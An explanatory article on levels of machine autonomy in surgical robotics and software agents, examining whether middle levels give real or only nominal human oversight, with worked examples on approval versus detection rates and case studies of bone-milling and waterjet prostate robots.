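# Levels of machine autonomy and whether the middle levels keep humans in control

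## What autonomy levels measure and what it means to be in control

A level of autonomy describes which parts of a task a machine does and which parts a person does. At the lowest level a person does everything by hand, and at the highest the machine works alone. Engineers have drawn up scales of autonomy for undersea vehicles, cars, surgical robots and, more recently, software agents. At the middle levels, the machine plans or acts while a person approves, monitors or takes over. These levels include supervised autonomy, in which the machine carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The middle levels are appealing because they use the machine's speed and precision while keeping a person in charge.

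Suppose a surgical robot scans a wound and displays a plan for closing it, with the position, depth and order of every stitch. The surgeon presses "approve", and the robot begins to sew. Formally, the surgeon made the decision. But if the surgeon would have approved the plan even with a stitch in the wrong place, the approval did nothing to protect the patient. Approval that a person would give whether the plan was good or bad is nominal approval. Effective oversight is supervision that makes bad actions measurably less likely to go through. Both can occur at the same level of an autonomy scale, with the same approval step.

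### Where the levels come from

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed the ways people could control remote undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank proposed two substitutes for fully autonomous machines, which did not exist for such work. The first was intermediate levels of automation, which would bring some of the benefits of autonomy. The second was supervisory control, in which a person hands tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them. Most later writers cite the following condensed version of the levels.

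| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing one and acting on it |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among the few |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Following the recommendation or not |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | Approving or refusing |
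| 6 | Carries out its choice after a limited period for objections | Vetoing in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports when its own rules call for it | Reading whatever arrives |
| 10 | Acts alone and disregards the person | Nothing |

For a surgeon, the important boundary is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the machine acts only if the surgeon approves, so inattention only delays the operation. At level 6, the machine acts unless the surgeon objects, so an inattentive surgeon lets the action go ahead. From level 7 up, the surgeon learns of an action afterwards, if at all.

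In the original wording of level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the condensed list gives the human "a restricted time to veto". A human with restricted time may not be able to use the veto, so the two versions of level 6 can describe different degrees of control.

The original table's title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and an operation contains many such steps. The suturing robot might be at level 5 for the plan as a whole and at level 7 for each stitch. The surgeon then gives plan approval, accepting or rejecting the whole plan before the machine starts. Under action approval, the surgeon would accept or reject each stitch just before the needle moved. A single grade for "the robot" doesn't show which kind of approval the surgeon gives. Sheridan later remarked that the levels "have been taken more seriously than were expected".

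Johnson and colleagues go further and doubt that the levels form a ranking at all. They separate two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, which is the ability to do a job without help, and self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. A machine on level 6 may be fully self-sufficient, able to do every part of the job, yet have no self-directedness because its work is entirely subject to human direction. How autonomous a machine is rated also depends on how broadly the task is defined. Some of the driverless cars that entered the Urban Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. They were semi-autonomous in the competition, but would be fully autonomous if the task were only to follow an empty road.

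The same level number means different things on different scales. At Level 3 on the 1978 list, the machine offers a short menu of options. On the scale for medical robots, Level 3 is conditional autonomy, in which the machine proposes a strategy and a person selects or approves it. In a Level 3 car, the driver may attend to other things until the system requests help.

Sheridan co-wrote one revision of the scheme, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. In the suturing example, cameras gather the information, software locates the edges of the wound, the robot proposes stitches for the surgeon to approve, and the robot sews. Three of the four functions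 are almost entirely automatic. The surgeon takes part only in the decision, and bases it on a picture that the machine drew. If the software has misplaced an edge, the plan will still look right on the screen, because the plan and the picture contain the same mistake.

Johnson and colleagues object that even the improved model sorts activities by type and leaves out how the person and the computer depend on each other. In their breakdown of a level 6 task, the person who approves an action depends on the computer for the action itself, the reasoning behind it and a statement of confidence. Without the reasoning and the confidence statement, the task would still be at level 6, but the person's approval would be worth much less.

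Both scales are still used. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites them as predecessors of the autonomy levels it applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. On the autonomy line of its risk rubric, an agent scores low if it needs a human for every action, medium if it acts while a human can intervene, and high if it has no real-time oversight. None of the rubric's twelve dimensions records how often the human stops an action, so the low score for requiring approval every time depends on the assumption that approval works.

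### Four jobs for the supervisor

A person on the middle levels can have any of four jobs, and each goes wrong in its own way.

Selecting among plans is the most active role for the surgeon, because nothing happens until the surgeon picks one, and picking requires some comparison. But if the machine filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they were, Johnson and colleagues point out that it is not obvious which of the two holds the power. Limiting the options can also help, however. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a classifier proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the machine proceeds alone. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, the person and machine together made more accurate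 decisions when the person had to choose from the set than when the person could choose freely.

A surgeon asked to approve a single plan has no other plan to compare it with. The surgeon must think of any alternative unaided, and the quickest way to finish the job is to approve the plan.

Under monitoring with a veto, the machine proceeds without the person's approval. To prevent harm, the person must notice what is happening, recognise it as a problem and act in time. The person therefore has to watch constantly and needs a working way to stop the machine. The 1978 diagram of level 6 showed the person having time to stop the computer but, oddly, had no stop function among its elements.

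The fourth job is taking over direct control on request. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) gives the example of a robot that sutures a wound by itself and calls the surgeon back for unexpected bleeding or any other departure from the standard procedure. The machine determines when the human gets involved, so bleeding that the robot fails to recognise produces no call. A surgeon who does get a call has to pick up an operation that the robot has been performing. Taking over can also be mechanically awkward. An experimental manipulator at MIT in the late 1970s needed a separate takeover state because the operator's control arm and the remote arm could be in different positions when the operator stepped in.

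That mismatch has a mental version called the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who watch a process instead of carrying it out lose awareness and skill. Watching is passive, attention slackens, and the feedback a surgeon would get from handling tissue is lost or altered. Awareness is already missing when the person has to take over, while skill fades over months of letting the machine do the suturing.

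### Five conditions for real control

Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, so an overseer is effective exactly when they meet four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. The second is epistemic access, which means sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of the situation and the available remedies. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through with it, which includes staying attentive. A job watching self-driving vehicles doesn't meet this condition if it is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The fourth is fitting intentions, since a person who could avert a risk must also want to.

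They add that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If they are right, a well-meaning surgeon who signed the plan but had no means of seeing its flaw was not an effective overseer and was not morally responsible for missing the flaw. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts the four conditions and draws on research on work design to add that overseers who find their role meaningful and can master it are more likely to have the right intentions, although no interface will correct the intentions of someone with a conflicting interest.

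Intentions and self-control are hard to inspect from outside. For judging a particular case it is more practical to check five things that leave traces in the design of the machine and the routine around it:

1. The person has the information that would distinguish a good plan from a bad one.
2. The person has the competence to judge that information.
3. The person has time to do so before the machine acts.
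4. The person has the power to refuse, and a refusal takes effect.
5. The person reaches a judgement and does not simply copy the machine's.

The first two split epistemic access into information and competence, because either can fail without the other. An expert can't judge well from a poor image, nor can a novice from a perfect one. Competence is especially hard to ensure here. Buyers often want a machine because it outperforms human experts, and then, as Sterz and colleagues note, appoint those same experts to oversee it.

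An overseer has the power to refuse only if refusing changes what happens. Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or interventions that the workplace ignores by default. A surgeon whose only alternative to the robot's plan is to abandon the operation halfway does have the power to refuse, but using it could seriously harm the patient.

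The fifth condition guards against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. A surgeon who meets the first four conditions can still fail this one by following the system despite having the correct scan nearby and enough time to check it. Complacency is a related problem. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, it arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Surgery involves a lot of manual work. People can also make the opposite mistake. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which overseers who trusted a system too little, or themselves too much, overrode correct output.

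If an approval fails any one of the five, there is reason to suspect that it is nominal. Passing all five makes control possible but doesn't show that the person exercises it. That has to be measured, and the easiest thing to measure is a poor guide to it.

### Why an approval rate proves little

Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 plans, 10 of which are bad. Reviewer A rejects 30 plans, 9 bad and 21 good. Reviewer B also rejects 30, but picks them at random without reading any. Each plan has a 3% chance of being rejected by B, so B stops 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 bad plans on average.

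| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Plans approved | 970 | 970 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Bad plans stopped, of 10 | 9 | 0.3 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 3% |
| False rejections, of 990 good plans | 21 | 29.7 |
| Bad plans let through | 1 | 9.7 |

The approval rate is the share of all requests that the person accepts, and the detection rate is the share of bad plans that the person stops. False rejections are good plans that the person turns down. A's approval is informative because a bad plan has a 10% chance of getting it and a good plan about a 98% chance. B approves good and bad plans alike with a probability of 97%, which makes the approval purely nominal. About 1 in 970 of the plans A approves is bad, compared with 1 in 100 for B, the same rate as with no review. In nearly three out of four runs, B stops no bad plans.

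If a reviewer approves 97% of 1,000 plans, ten of which are bad, the 30 rejections could include all ten bad plans or none, so the detection rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%. A flawless reviewer would approve 99% of the plans, only one percentage point less than somebody who always pressed the approve button. The approval rate becomes informative only when the reviewer rejects fewer plans than there are bad ones. For example, a reviewer who rejects 5 of the 1,000 cannot have stopped more than half of the ten bad plans.

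The detection rate can also mislead on its own. Anyone can reach 100% by rejecting every plan, but they would also reject 990 sound ones, so the rate should be reported with the number of false rejections.

A hospital can read the approval rate off the robot's log. To measure the detection rate, it has to know which plans were bad, and in ordinary use it may find that out only when a patient is harmed, or never. In a seeded-error test, the hospital instead inserts a plan with a known flaw, makes sure the robot cannot carry it out, and records whether the supervisor stops it. Ten such plans are enough to tell the two reviewers apart, provided the planted flaws are about as easy to spot as real ones. On average, A would stop nine, while B would have only about a 0.3% chance of stopping three or more.

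## The six-level scale for medical robots

By 2016 the car industry had a standard set of levels for automated driving, but medical robotics had no equivalent. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The two-page editorial grew out of a 2016 meeting in Washington, and its twelve authors include engineers, a neurosurgeon and a science fiction writer. They offered the scale as "one possible framework" to start a discussion. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026) still uses it to map the field.

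| Level | Example from Yang and colleagues | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | A remotely operated robot that scales the surgeon's hand movements | Makes every movement |
| 1, robot assistance | A surgical robot that guides or restrains the instrument | Keeps continuous control |
| 2, task autonomy | A robot that sews a running suture where the surgeon indicated | Specifies and starts the task, monitors, intervenes if needed |
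| 3, conditional autonomy | A powered artificial leg that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts itself | Selects or approves a strategy |
| 4, high autonomy | A "robotic resident" that operates under an attending surgeon | Supervises a machine that makes medical decisions |
| 5, full autonomy | A "robotic surgeon" that can perform an entire surgery | Nothing |

A level 0 robot passes on the surgeon's movements. Even if it scales them, Yang and colleagues count the result as the motion the surgeon wanted. A level 1 robot can resist the surgeon's hand, for instance with virtual fixtures, software boundaries that hold an instrument to a path or keep it out of a forbidden region.

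The surgeon's control changes from continuous at level 1 to discrete at level 2. A level 1 surgeon steers the instrument the whole time. At level 2, the surgeon indicates where a suture should go, for example, then starts the robot and acts again only to intervene. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, 2021) depicts this as a switch that gives the machine control for the length of the task and then returns it to the surgeon.

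At level 3 the robot generates the strategy, whereas at level 2 the surgeon supplies all the information that goes into the plan. In Attanasio and colleagues' suturing example for level 3, the system uses live images to work out the stitching points and the length of each stitch, and the surgeon only approves the result.

At level 4 the robot makes medical decisions. Yang and colleagues don't define the term, and it can be hard to tell a medical decision from a task strategy. The spacing of stitches is clearly a matter of strategy and whether to remove a piece of bowel is clearly a medical decision, but a plan for how much bone to cut away involves both. Attanasio and colleagues distinguish the levels by scope, with a level 3 robot planning one task and a level 4 robot planning a sequence of tasks. The distinction could matter legally because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates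 medical devices but not the practice of medicine, and Yang and colleagues think that a level 5 robot, and possibly a level 4 one, would be practising medicine.

### Approval without watching

The definition of level 3 is odd. Yang and colleagues require a person to select or approve the strategy, but then say that such a surgical robot "can perform a task without close oversight". A surgeon could therefore study the plan for ten minutes, approve it and look away while the robot carries it out.

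The artificial leg is not a helpful example. Its wearer gives it no direct attention, which fits the remark about oversight, but is not shown a list of possible steps to choose from. Perhaps the wish to walk counts as a kind of selection, but it is very different from a surgeon's approval of an operating plan.

Approval and monitoring protect a patient against different faults. With the suturing robot, the surgeon approves the plan before the first stitch and can catch an error in it, such as a stitch too close to the edge of the wound. Approval cannot prevent a misplaced stitch if the plan is sound but a deep breath then moves the tissue by three millimetres, so a person or a sensor also has to watch the sewing. Monitoring alone can also fail, because a surgeon who never examined the plan may recognise a misplaced stitch only when the needle is already through. Late detection is worse with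 a milling tool, because a surgeon can take out a stitch but cannot put back bone.

Level 3 requires human approval but leaves open whether anyone monitors the robot. By contrast, the surgeon monitors the level 2 suturing robot and a qualified doctor supervises the level 4 robot, so a hospital that moved up the scale one level at a time could stop watching at level 3 and would have to start again at level 4. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) add to their own version of the levels that the surgeon "may supervise the procedure at any level", which permits supervision but doesn't require it.

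The guarantee is also weaker if the robot can change its plan. Lee and colleagues and Attanasio and colleagues both include updating the plan during the operation in their definitions of level 3, and neither definition requires the robot to check an update with the surgeon. The robot may therefore sew stitch 12 somewhere other than where the surgeon approved it. The new position will often be better, because the tissue has moved, but the surgeon hasn't approved it and can catch a mistake only by monitoring the robot.

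The definition also does not distinguish considered approval from nominal approval. In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019), Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues argue that to decide competently, a level 3 surgeon must understand why the robot proposes a strategy, be able to compare it with the alternatives, and have enough time to form a preference. They regard the surgeon's part as "perfunctory validation" when these conditions are not met. They suggest that robots may need to explain their strategies, especially those learned from data, and they expect the problem to grow if robots begin to learn from other robots' plans.

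### "In control to a significant extent"

Yang and colleagues write that on levels 1 to 4 the treating physician "is still in control to a significant extent", because the robot essentially does what the physician commands and fills in a varying amount of detail. They give no test for what counts as significant. Ficuciello and colleagues treat this as a requirement and work out what it would take to meet it on each level up to 3. They borrow the idea of meaningful human control from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which the campaign group Article 36 pointed out that a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on is "in the loop" without controlling anything.

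At level 1, the surgeon can stay in control fairly easily. A virtual fixture can work against the surgeon's intention, so the surgeon must be able to override it and have the time and information to know when to do so. This is not hard if the surgeon drew the forbidden region, but if the robot learned where to draw it, Ficuciello and colleagues think the surgeon has to check more often. Two robots on the same level can therefore need quite different amounts of attention.

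How hard it is to supervise a Level 2 robot depends on the tissue. Bone stays still, and a robot can measure it precisely. Bowel shifts with breathing and blood flow, so the supervisor has more to notice, gets less warning, and must also judge whether the robot has adapted well to each shift. The supervisor's skill matters too. Few surgeons can sew tiny blood vessels, and one reason to automate the task is to let less expert surgeons offer the operation, but those surgeons may be unable to tell when the robot is sewing badly. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether training could close this gap but do not answer the question.

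They set level 4 aside as too speculative, but the claim looks weakest there, because a robot that makes medical decisions is hardly doing what the physician commands unless a medical decision counts as a detail. The comparison with a resident gives the claim some support, since an attending surgeon controls a resident by being able to stop the resident and take over the instruments. But that kind of control needs a supervisor who can still operate, and Yang and colleagues themselves warn that dexterity and basic surgical skills may decline as robots do more of the work. In some microsurgery the robot would work beyond the limits of the human hand, so even a skilled supervisor could stop it but not finish the operation.

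So the claim is reasonable for level 1. For levels 2 to 4, it could be true in a hospital with the right staff, screens and time, but a robot can be graded at any of these levels even if the hospital has none of them.

Ficuciello and colleagues also question whether more human control is always better for the patient. If a robot plans and acts faster than any human, waiting for approval may do harm. They consider letting the robot start unless the surgeon vetoes it within a short period, which would move it from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's list. For some emergencies, such as severe bleeding from an aneurysm, they raise the possibility of removing even the veto. They call this restricted unconditional autonomy and place it between levels 3 and 4 of the medical scale, because the robot would decide alone but only on a small task. No robot had reached this level when they wrote.

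### Rival versions

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes safety standards for electrical devices. Its 2017 technical report *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC/TR 60601-4-1) instead divides the work into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. A person, a machine or both can perform each function. Even without sharing, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to divide the work, more than six levels can express.

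Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens treated deciding what to do as a single function. The IEC splits it into generating options and selecting one, and the boundary between the two falls in the middle of level 3. Describing the suturing robot by the four functions also gives information that its level number leaves out.

| Function | Level 2 | Level 3, surgeon watches | Level 3, surgeon looks away |
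|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the plan | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| Select or approve it | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| Execute it | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Monitor the execution | Surgeon | Surgeon and robot | Robot |

The scale of Yang and colleagues gives the last two columns the same grade. A drawback of the finer division is that it doesn't produce a single number. The IEC report describes three grading methods, one that uses verbal descriptions, one that is binary and one that weights the functions. Chinzei, who led the project for the first safety standard for surgical robots, notes in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (2019) that the report contains no way to convert a grade from one method to another.

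Tamás Haidegger, an engineer in Budapest, kept six levels and tried to fit them to the IEC's terms. He grades a robot largely by how much of the operation it does. At level 2, the robot completes single tasks or parts of tasks, such as drilling bone or closing a wound. At level 3, which he calls "supervised autonomy", it completes large sections of a procedure while a person who knows what is going on supervises every action. At level 4, it performs whole procedures from a plan that a person has approved, and the person keeps only an emergency stop.

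Haidegger's scale reverses the order of supervision and approval in Yang and colleagues' version. A surgeon told that a robot is "level 3" should expect to approve a plan on Yang's scale, but to watch throughout on Haidegger's. Haidegger's name for level 3, "supervised autonomy", can also confuse readers, because in its ordinary sense the term already describes the suturing robot on Yang's level 2. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, call the surgeon's supervision essential at level 2, since the surgeon has to recognise and solve any problems. From level 3 up, they expect the robot to recognise problems itself and either handle them or ask a human to take over.

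Attanasio and colleagues stay closer to the original scale and make it more precise. They distinguish automatic behaviour, which is predictable and can handle only small variations, from autonomous behaviour, which uses planning to handle large ones. They also specify that a level 2 robot cannot set any parameter of its plan. At level 4 they call for constant supervision, whereas Yang and colleagues asked only for supervision.

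The scale that Lee and colleagues use, Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), combines these versions with comments from surgeons and grades each robot by the most autonomous thing it can do. Level 0 means that no robot is used, so every surgical robot is at least level 1. A level 3 robot proposes strategies for the surgeon to choose from or revise. A level 4 robot picks the best strategy itself and needs the surgeon's approval to begin, but must then be able to finish without help. Yang and colleagues had placed robots that select a strategy for the surgeon to approve at level 3. A robot that presents one finished plan for approval may therefore be level 3 on their scale and level 4 on LASR.

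Later authors have loosened the definitions further. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) presents LASR as the most widely adopted scale, but its summary of level 3 describes a robot that performs entire tasks while a surgeon oversees it and can intervene. This summary omits the choice among strategies and requires the monitoring that LASR left optional.

*In vitro development of the Autonomous Colonoscope Robot System (ACRS)* (2026) departs furthest from the original definition of the levels, and does so openly. It reports tests in which a robot pushed a colonoscope through a training model of the bowel. A run counted as level 4 if the robot got through alone and as level 3 if a person had to help it past a spot where the software could not decide what to do. These labels are useful for recording success and failure, but the same robot could change level between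 runs without any change in who was supposed to plan, approve or watch.

### Two machines with several grades each

The da Vinci system is the most common surgical robot. The surgeon sits at a console, and instruments inside the patient reproduce the surgeon's hand movements. By contrast, the best-known orthopaedic milling robot, TSolution One (formerly ROBODOC), cuts a cavity in bone for an artificial joint by following a plan made from scans of the patient. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, give milling robots a higher grade than anyone else does.

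| Machine | Level | Who puts it there | What decides the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci | 0 | Attanasio and colleagues | The machine makes no decisions |
| da Vinci | 1 | Lee and colleagues | There is a robot, and it assists |
| Bone milling | 2 | Ficuciello and colleagues | The robot performs one designated task |
| Bone milling | 3 | Lee and colleagues | The system generates a plan for the patient |
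| Bone milling | 4 | Gumbs and colleagues | The machine, and not a hand, removes the tissue |

Researchers who disagree about the da Vinci's level all accept that the surgeon controls every movement, but they define level 0 differently. Yang and colleagues define it as a robot without autonomy, while Lee and colleagues define it as an operation without a robot. The da Vinci also filters out the tremor of the surgeon's hands, which could fit level 0 or level 1 because it can be regarded as faithfully transmitting what the surgeon meant or as giving a little help. Haidegger lists both teleoperation and tremor filtering under level 1.

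Attanasio and colleagues found commercial robots mostly at level 0, and three years later Lee and colleagues found most cleared robots at level 1. Most of that apparent rise comes from the change in numbering. A reader who doesn't know about the change could conclude that surgical robots had gained a level of autonomy.

Bone-milling robots are harder to grade, because the choice between levels 2 and 3 depends on who made the plan, and researchers disagree about that. The planning software runs on a workstation before the operation, and the arm then follows the plan. If only the arm is graded, the robot is carrying out a specified task. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) grades dental robots this way and puts those that drill the jaw to a preoperative plan on level 2. If the software counts as part of the robot, the robot has generated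 a strategy and the surgeon has approved it, which is level 3.

Gumbs and colleagues base the level on who performs the step that alters tissue. They call the milling a level 4 action because the robot removes the bone in a programmed sequence after the surgeon has validated the plan and matched it to the patient's anatomy. By the same reasoning, they place laser eye surgery at level 4 and say that pacemakers function at level 5 "in all but name", since a pacemaker senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved.

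They have a good point about how much autonomy medicine has already accepted, but their criterion doesn't work for assigning the six levels. In Yang and colleagues' own example of level 2, the machine also puts the needle through the tissue. If that were enough for level 4, levels 2 and 3 would be almost empty. The milling robot makes no medical decision during the cut, and a surgeon has approved the plan. The pacemaker is another example of what Johnson and colleagues saw in driverless cars, that a machine looks more autonomous the more narrowly one defines its task.

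The surgeon's role is the same whether the milling robot is graded 2, 3 or 4. Chinzei describes an operator who approves the cutting path and then monitors the machine. A reader could not tell from the grade alone that both safeguards are present.

### A shared vocabulary and the question of risk

The scale still has some use despite these disagreements. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", reasoning that the systems it clears have no autonomy and need the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That description fits the da Vinci much better than it fits a milling robot. Lee and colleagues could show the mismatch because they had separate names for a robot that copies a hand and a robot that executes a plan. Gumbs and colleagues argue that an operating room is safe only if people name, evaluate and govern the autonomy of every tool in it, and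 that takes a common set of words, even if people use them differently. Laboratory researchers dispute more generally whether levels help anyone design a machine.

The strongest objection to the scale in surgery is that risk depends on the procedure. Lee and colleagues concede this about their own version. One robot they place at level 3 harvests hair follicles for transplants, and if it damages a few, the patient loses some hair, whereas a surgeon using a level 1 robot can tear an artery. Yang and colleagues likewise expect level 3 robots to raise very different technical and regulatory problems in the home than in surgery.

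The sources seem to disagree about whether more autonomy means more risk. Yang and colleagues write that the risk of a harmful malfunction will increase as oversight decreases and robots perceive, decide and act more for themselves. According to Chinzei, one of the IEC report's most important messages is that more autonomy does not necessarily mean more risk, or less autonomy less risk. IEC also lists a possible decrease in overall risk among the reasons for adopting autonomy. Both positions can hold if the first is about one robot doing one operation and the second compares different operations. If the surgeon stops watching a given robot, there is one less chance to catch a malfunction. But across operations, the level predicts little about risk, because the tissue, the tool and the quality of the machine vary too. Chinzei adds that autonomy introduces no new kind of hazard but does create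 new ways for a hazardous situation to arise, such as an operator losing track of what the machine is doing, which has already led to fatal accidents in aviation.

Several authors have tried to add the missing context. Nagy and Haidegger grade the surroundings and the difficulty of the task separately from the autonomy, each from 1 to 5. Rigid bone rates a 3 for surroundings, and living tissue that moves and changes shape rates a 5. Suturing rates a 4 for difficulty, and stopping acute bleeding rates a 5. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* (2026) describes a trend towards judging autonomy for each task or subtask rather than for the whole operation. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends reporting four things together: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the work can proceed without further input; and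 which people set the goals, approve high-risk actions, override the system and answer for the outcome. A report on a milling robot would then have to identify who approves the cutting plan and who can stop the cutter.

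## Surgical robots in hospitals that carry out an approved plan

Few surgical robots on the American market carry out a plan by themselves. Lee and colleagues searched for surgical robots in three FDA databases in 2023, two of clearance decisions since January 2015 and one of registered devices. One researcher screened 37,981 records, read 6,445 documents in full and identified 49 robots in the relevant ones.

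| Level | Robots | With clinical test data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 13 | da Vinci |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | TSolution One (bone milling), ARTAS iX (hair transplants), iSR'obot Mona Lisa (prostate biopsy) |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | None |

Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data, but these included six of the seven above level 1. Lee and colleagues left out radiotherapy robots, which need no incision. Those machines also deliver a planned treatment while a clinician supervises, so the count of seven understates how common robots that follow an approved plan are in hospitals.

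The three level 3 robots received their first clearances in 2011 and 2015. Since the search ended, the FDA has cleared further versions of level 2 machines. These include HYDROS, the successor to AquaBeam (FDA, 2024), an updated HYDROS (FDA, 2025), and AquaBeam itself, which received another clearance in June (FDA, 2026). The consultancy Innolitics republishes FDA files with lists of related devices, and its list for *TSolution® One Total Knee Application* (2020) now includes a March 2026 clearance for TMINI, a handheld knee tool that compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand.

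### A knee replacement with the TSolution One

The TSolution One mills the ends of the thigh bone and shin bone so that an artificial knee fits. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes how surgeons in Singapore use it.

The patient first has a CT scan, which a workstation turns into a three-dimensional model of the bones. The surgeon chooses the type and size of the implant and positions it on the model so that the hip, knee and ankle will lie in a straight line. This takes 15 to 20 minutes, and it means the surgeon helps make the plan as well as approving it. The surgeon has a good chance of noticing an implant that is the wrong size or rotated by a few degrees, because the software shows the planned result from all sides and the operation has not started. A bone edge that the software has drawn in the wrong place is harder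 to catch, because the surgeon would have to go back to the scan to find it.

In the operating room, the team clamps the leg in a holder, opens the knee and connects both bones rigidly to the robot with pins. If the leg is badly placed, part of the knee lies outside the cutter's range. The team checks for this beforehand, and the robot also detects it, though sometimes too late to continue the operation with the robot. An employee of the manufacturer, THINK Surgical, has to be on site to control the robot and deal with such errors, so the surgeon does not supervise it alone.

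The next step is registration, which locates the planned cuts on the real leg. The surgeon touches a series of landmarks on each bone with a probe, and the software matches them to the plan. If this match is wrong, a sound plan can still produce a bad cut. For example, if the match for the shin bone is tilted by 3°, the robot will tilt the cut by 3°, and on a surface 70 mm wide one edge will be about 3.7 mm too high (70 × tan 3°). The cut will still be flat and smooth, and the approved plan would not show the error, so the surgeon might discover it only when fitting a trial implant, after the robot has removed the bone.

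The surgeon then starts the robot, which makes all the cuts while the surgeon watches the cutter and a screen. According to Liow and colleagues, the robot cannot tell one type of tissue from another, so the surgeon has to hold tendons and ligaments out of the cutter's path or stop the machine. A tendon that slips in front of the cutter is visible in the open wound, and an attentive surgeon may have time to react. Tissue behind the bone is harder to see. The bone may also shift during milling. The surgeon could easily miss a movement of a millimetre or two, but the robot has its own system for monitoring bone movement.

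The surgeon stops the robot by pressing a button on a handheld control. THINK Surgical's application to the FDA, which appears in Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019), describes the button as mechanically latched, meaning it stays down once pressed. Pressing it cannot undo cuts the robot has already made. The surgeon also could not correct the plan and continue, at least on the version that Liow and colleagues used, since they list changes to the plan during surgery among the features it still needed. If the plan turns out to be wrong, the surgeon has to abandon the robot and finish by hand.

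### A prostate operation with AquaBeam

AquaBeam treats men whose enlarged prostate obstructs the flow of urine. According to *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery*, the surgeon inserts the waterjet probe through the urethra, fixes it to an arm and then places an ultrasound probe in the rectum. The surgeon uses the ultrasound image to map the tissue that the jet should remove. *Integrated management strategies for benign prostatic hyperplasia* lists the structures that the map has to spare: the bladder neck, the ejaculatory ducts and the external sphincter (the muscle that holds back urine). The robot then moves and rotates a jet of salt water to cut away the mapped tissue.

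The surgeon plans on a live image with the probe already in place, so there is no earlier scan to match to the body. That removes the kind of registration error that could tilt a knee cut. The main danger is a boundary drawn in the wrong place, for example one that runs into the sphincter. The surgeon can check the boundary against the live image before starting the jet. *Minimally invasive treatments for benign prostatic hyperplasia* puts the average cutting time at about 4 to 5 minutes, and soft tissue can move as the jet works. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for AQUABEAM System* defines this type of device as one that can image the treatment area, or pairs with something that can, to monitor progress. The surgeon can therefore watch the cut, but has only seconds or minutes to notice a problem on an ultrasound screen.

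HYDROS software does part of the mapping by marking the position of the nozzle, the outline of the prostate and four landmarks, including where treatment should start and end. Innolitics notes that the surgeon can adjust the landmarks. Lee and colleagues graded AquaBeam as level 2. HYDROS is closer to level 3, because the surgeon can now accept the software's map instead of drawing one. How carefully the surgeon needs to check the map depends on how often the software is wrong, but according to Innolitics, the public summary for the 2024 clearance contains no performance figures for the software and no clinical study.

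### How often surgeons finished by hand

The longest record of stopped operations comes from ROBODOC, the predecessor of the TSolution One. *Cement Removal from the Femur Using the ROBODOC System* reports that surgeons have used the robot since 1992 and that it received FDA clearance in 2008.

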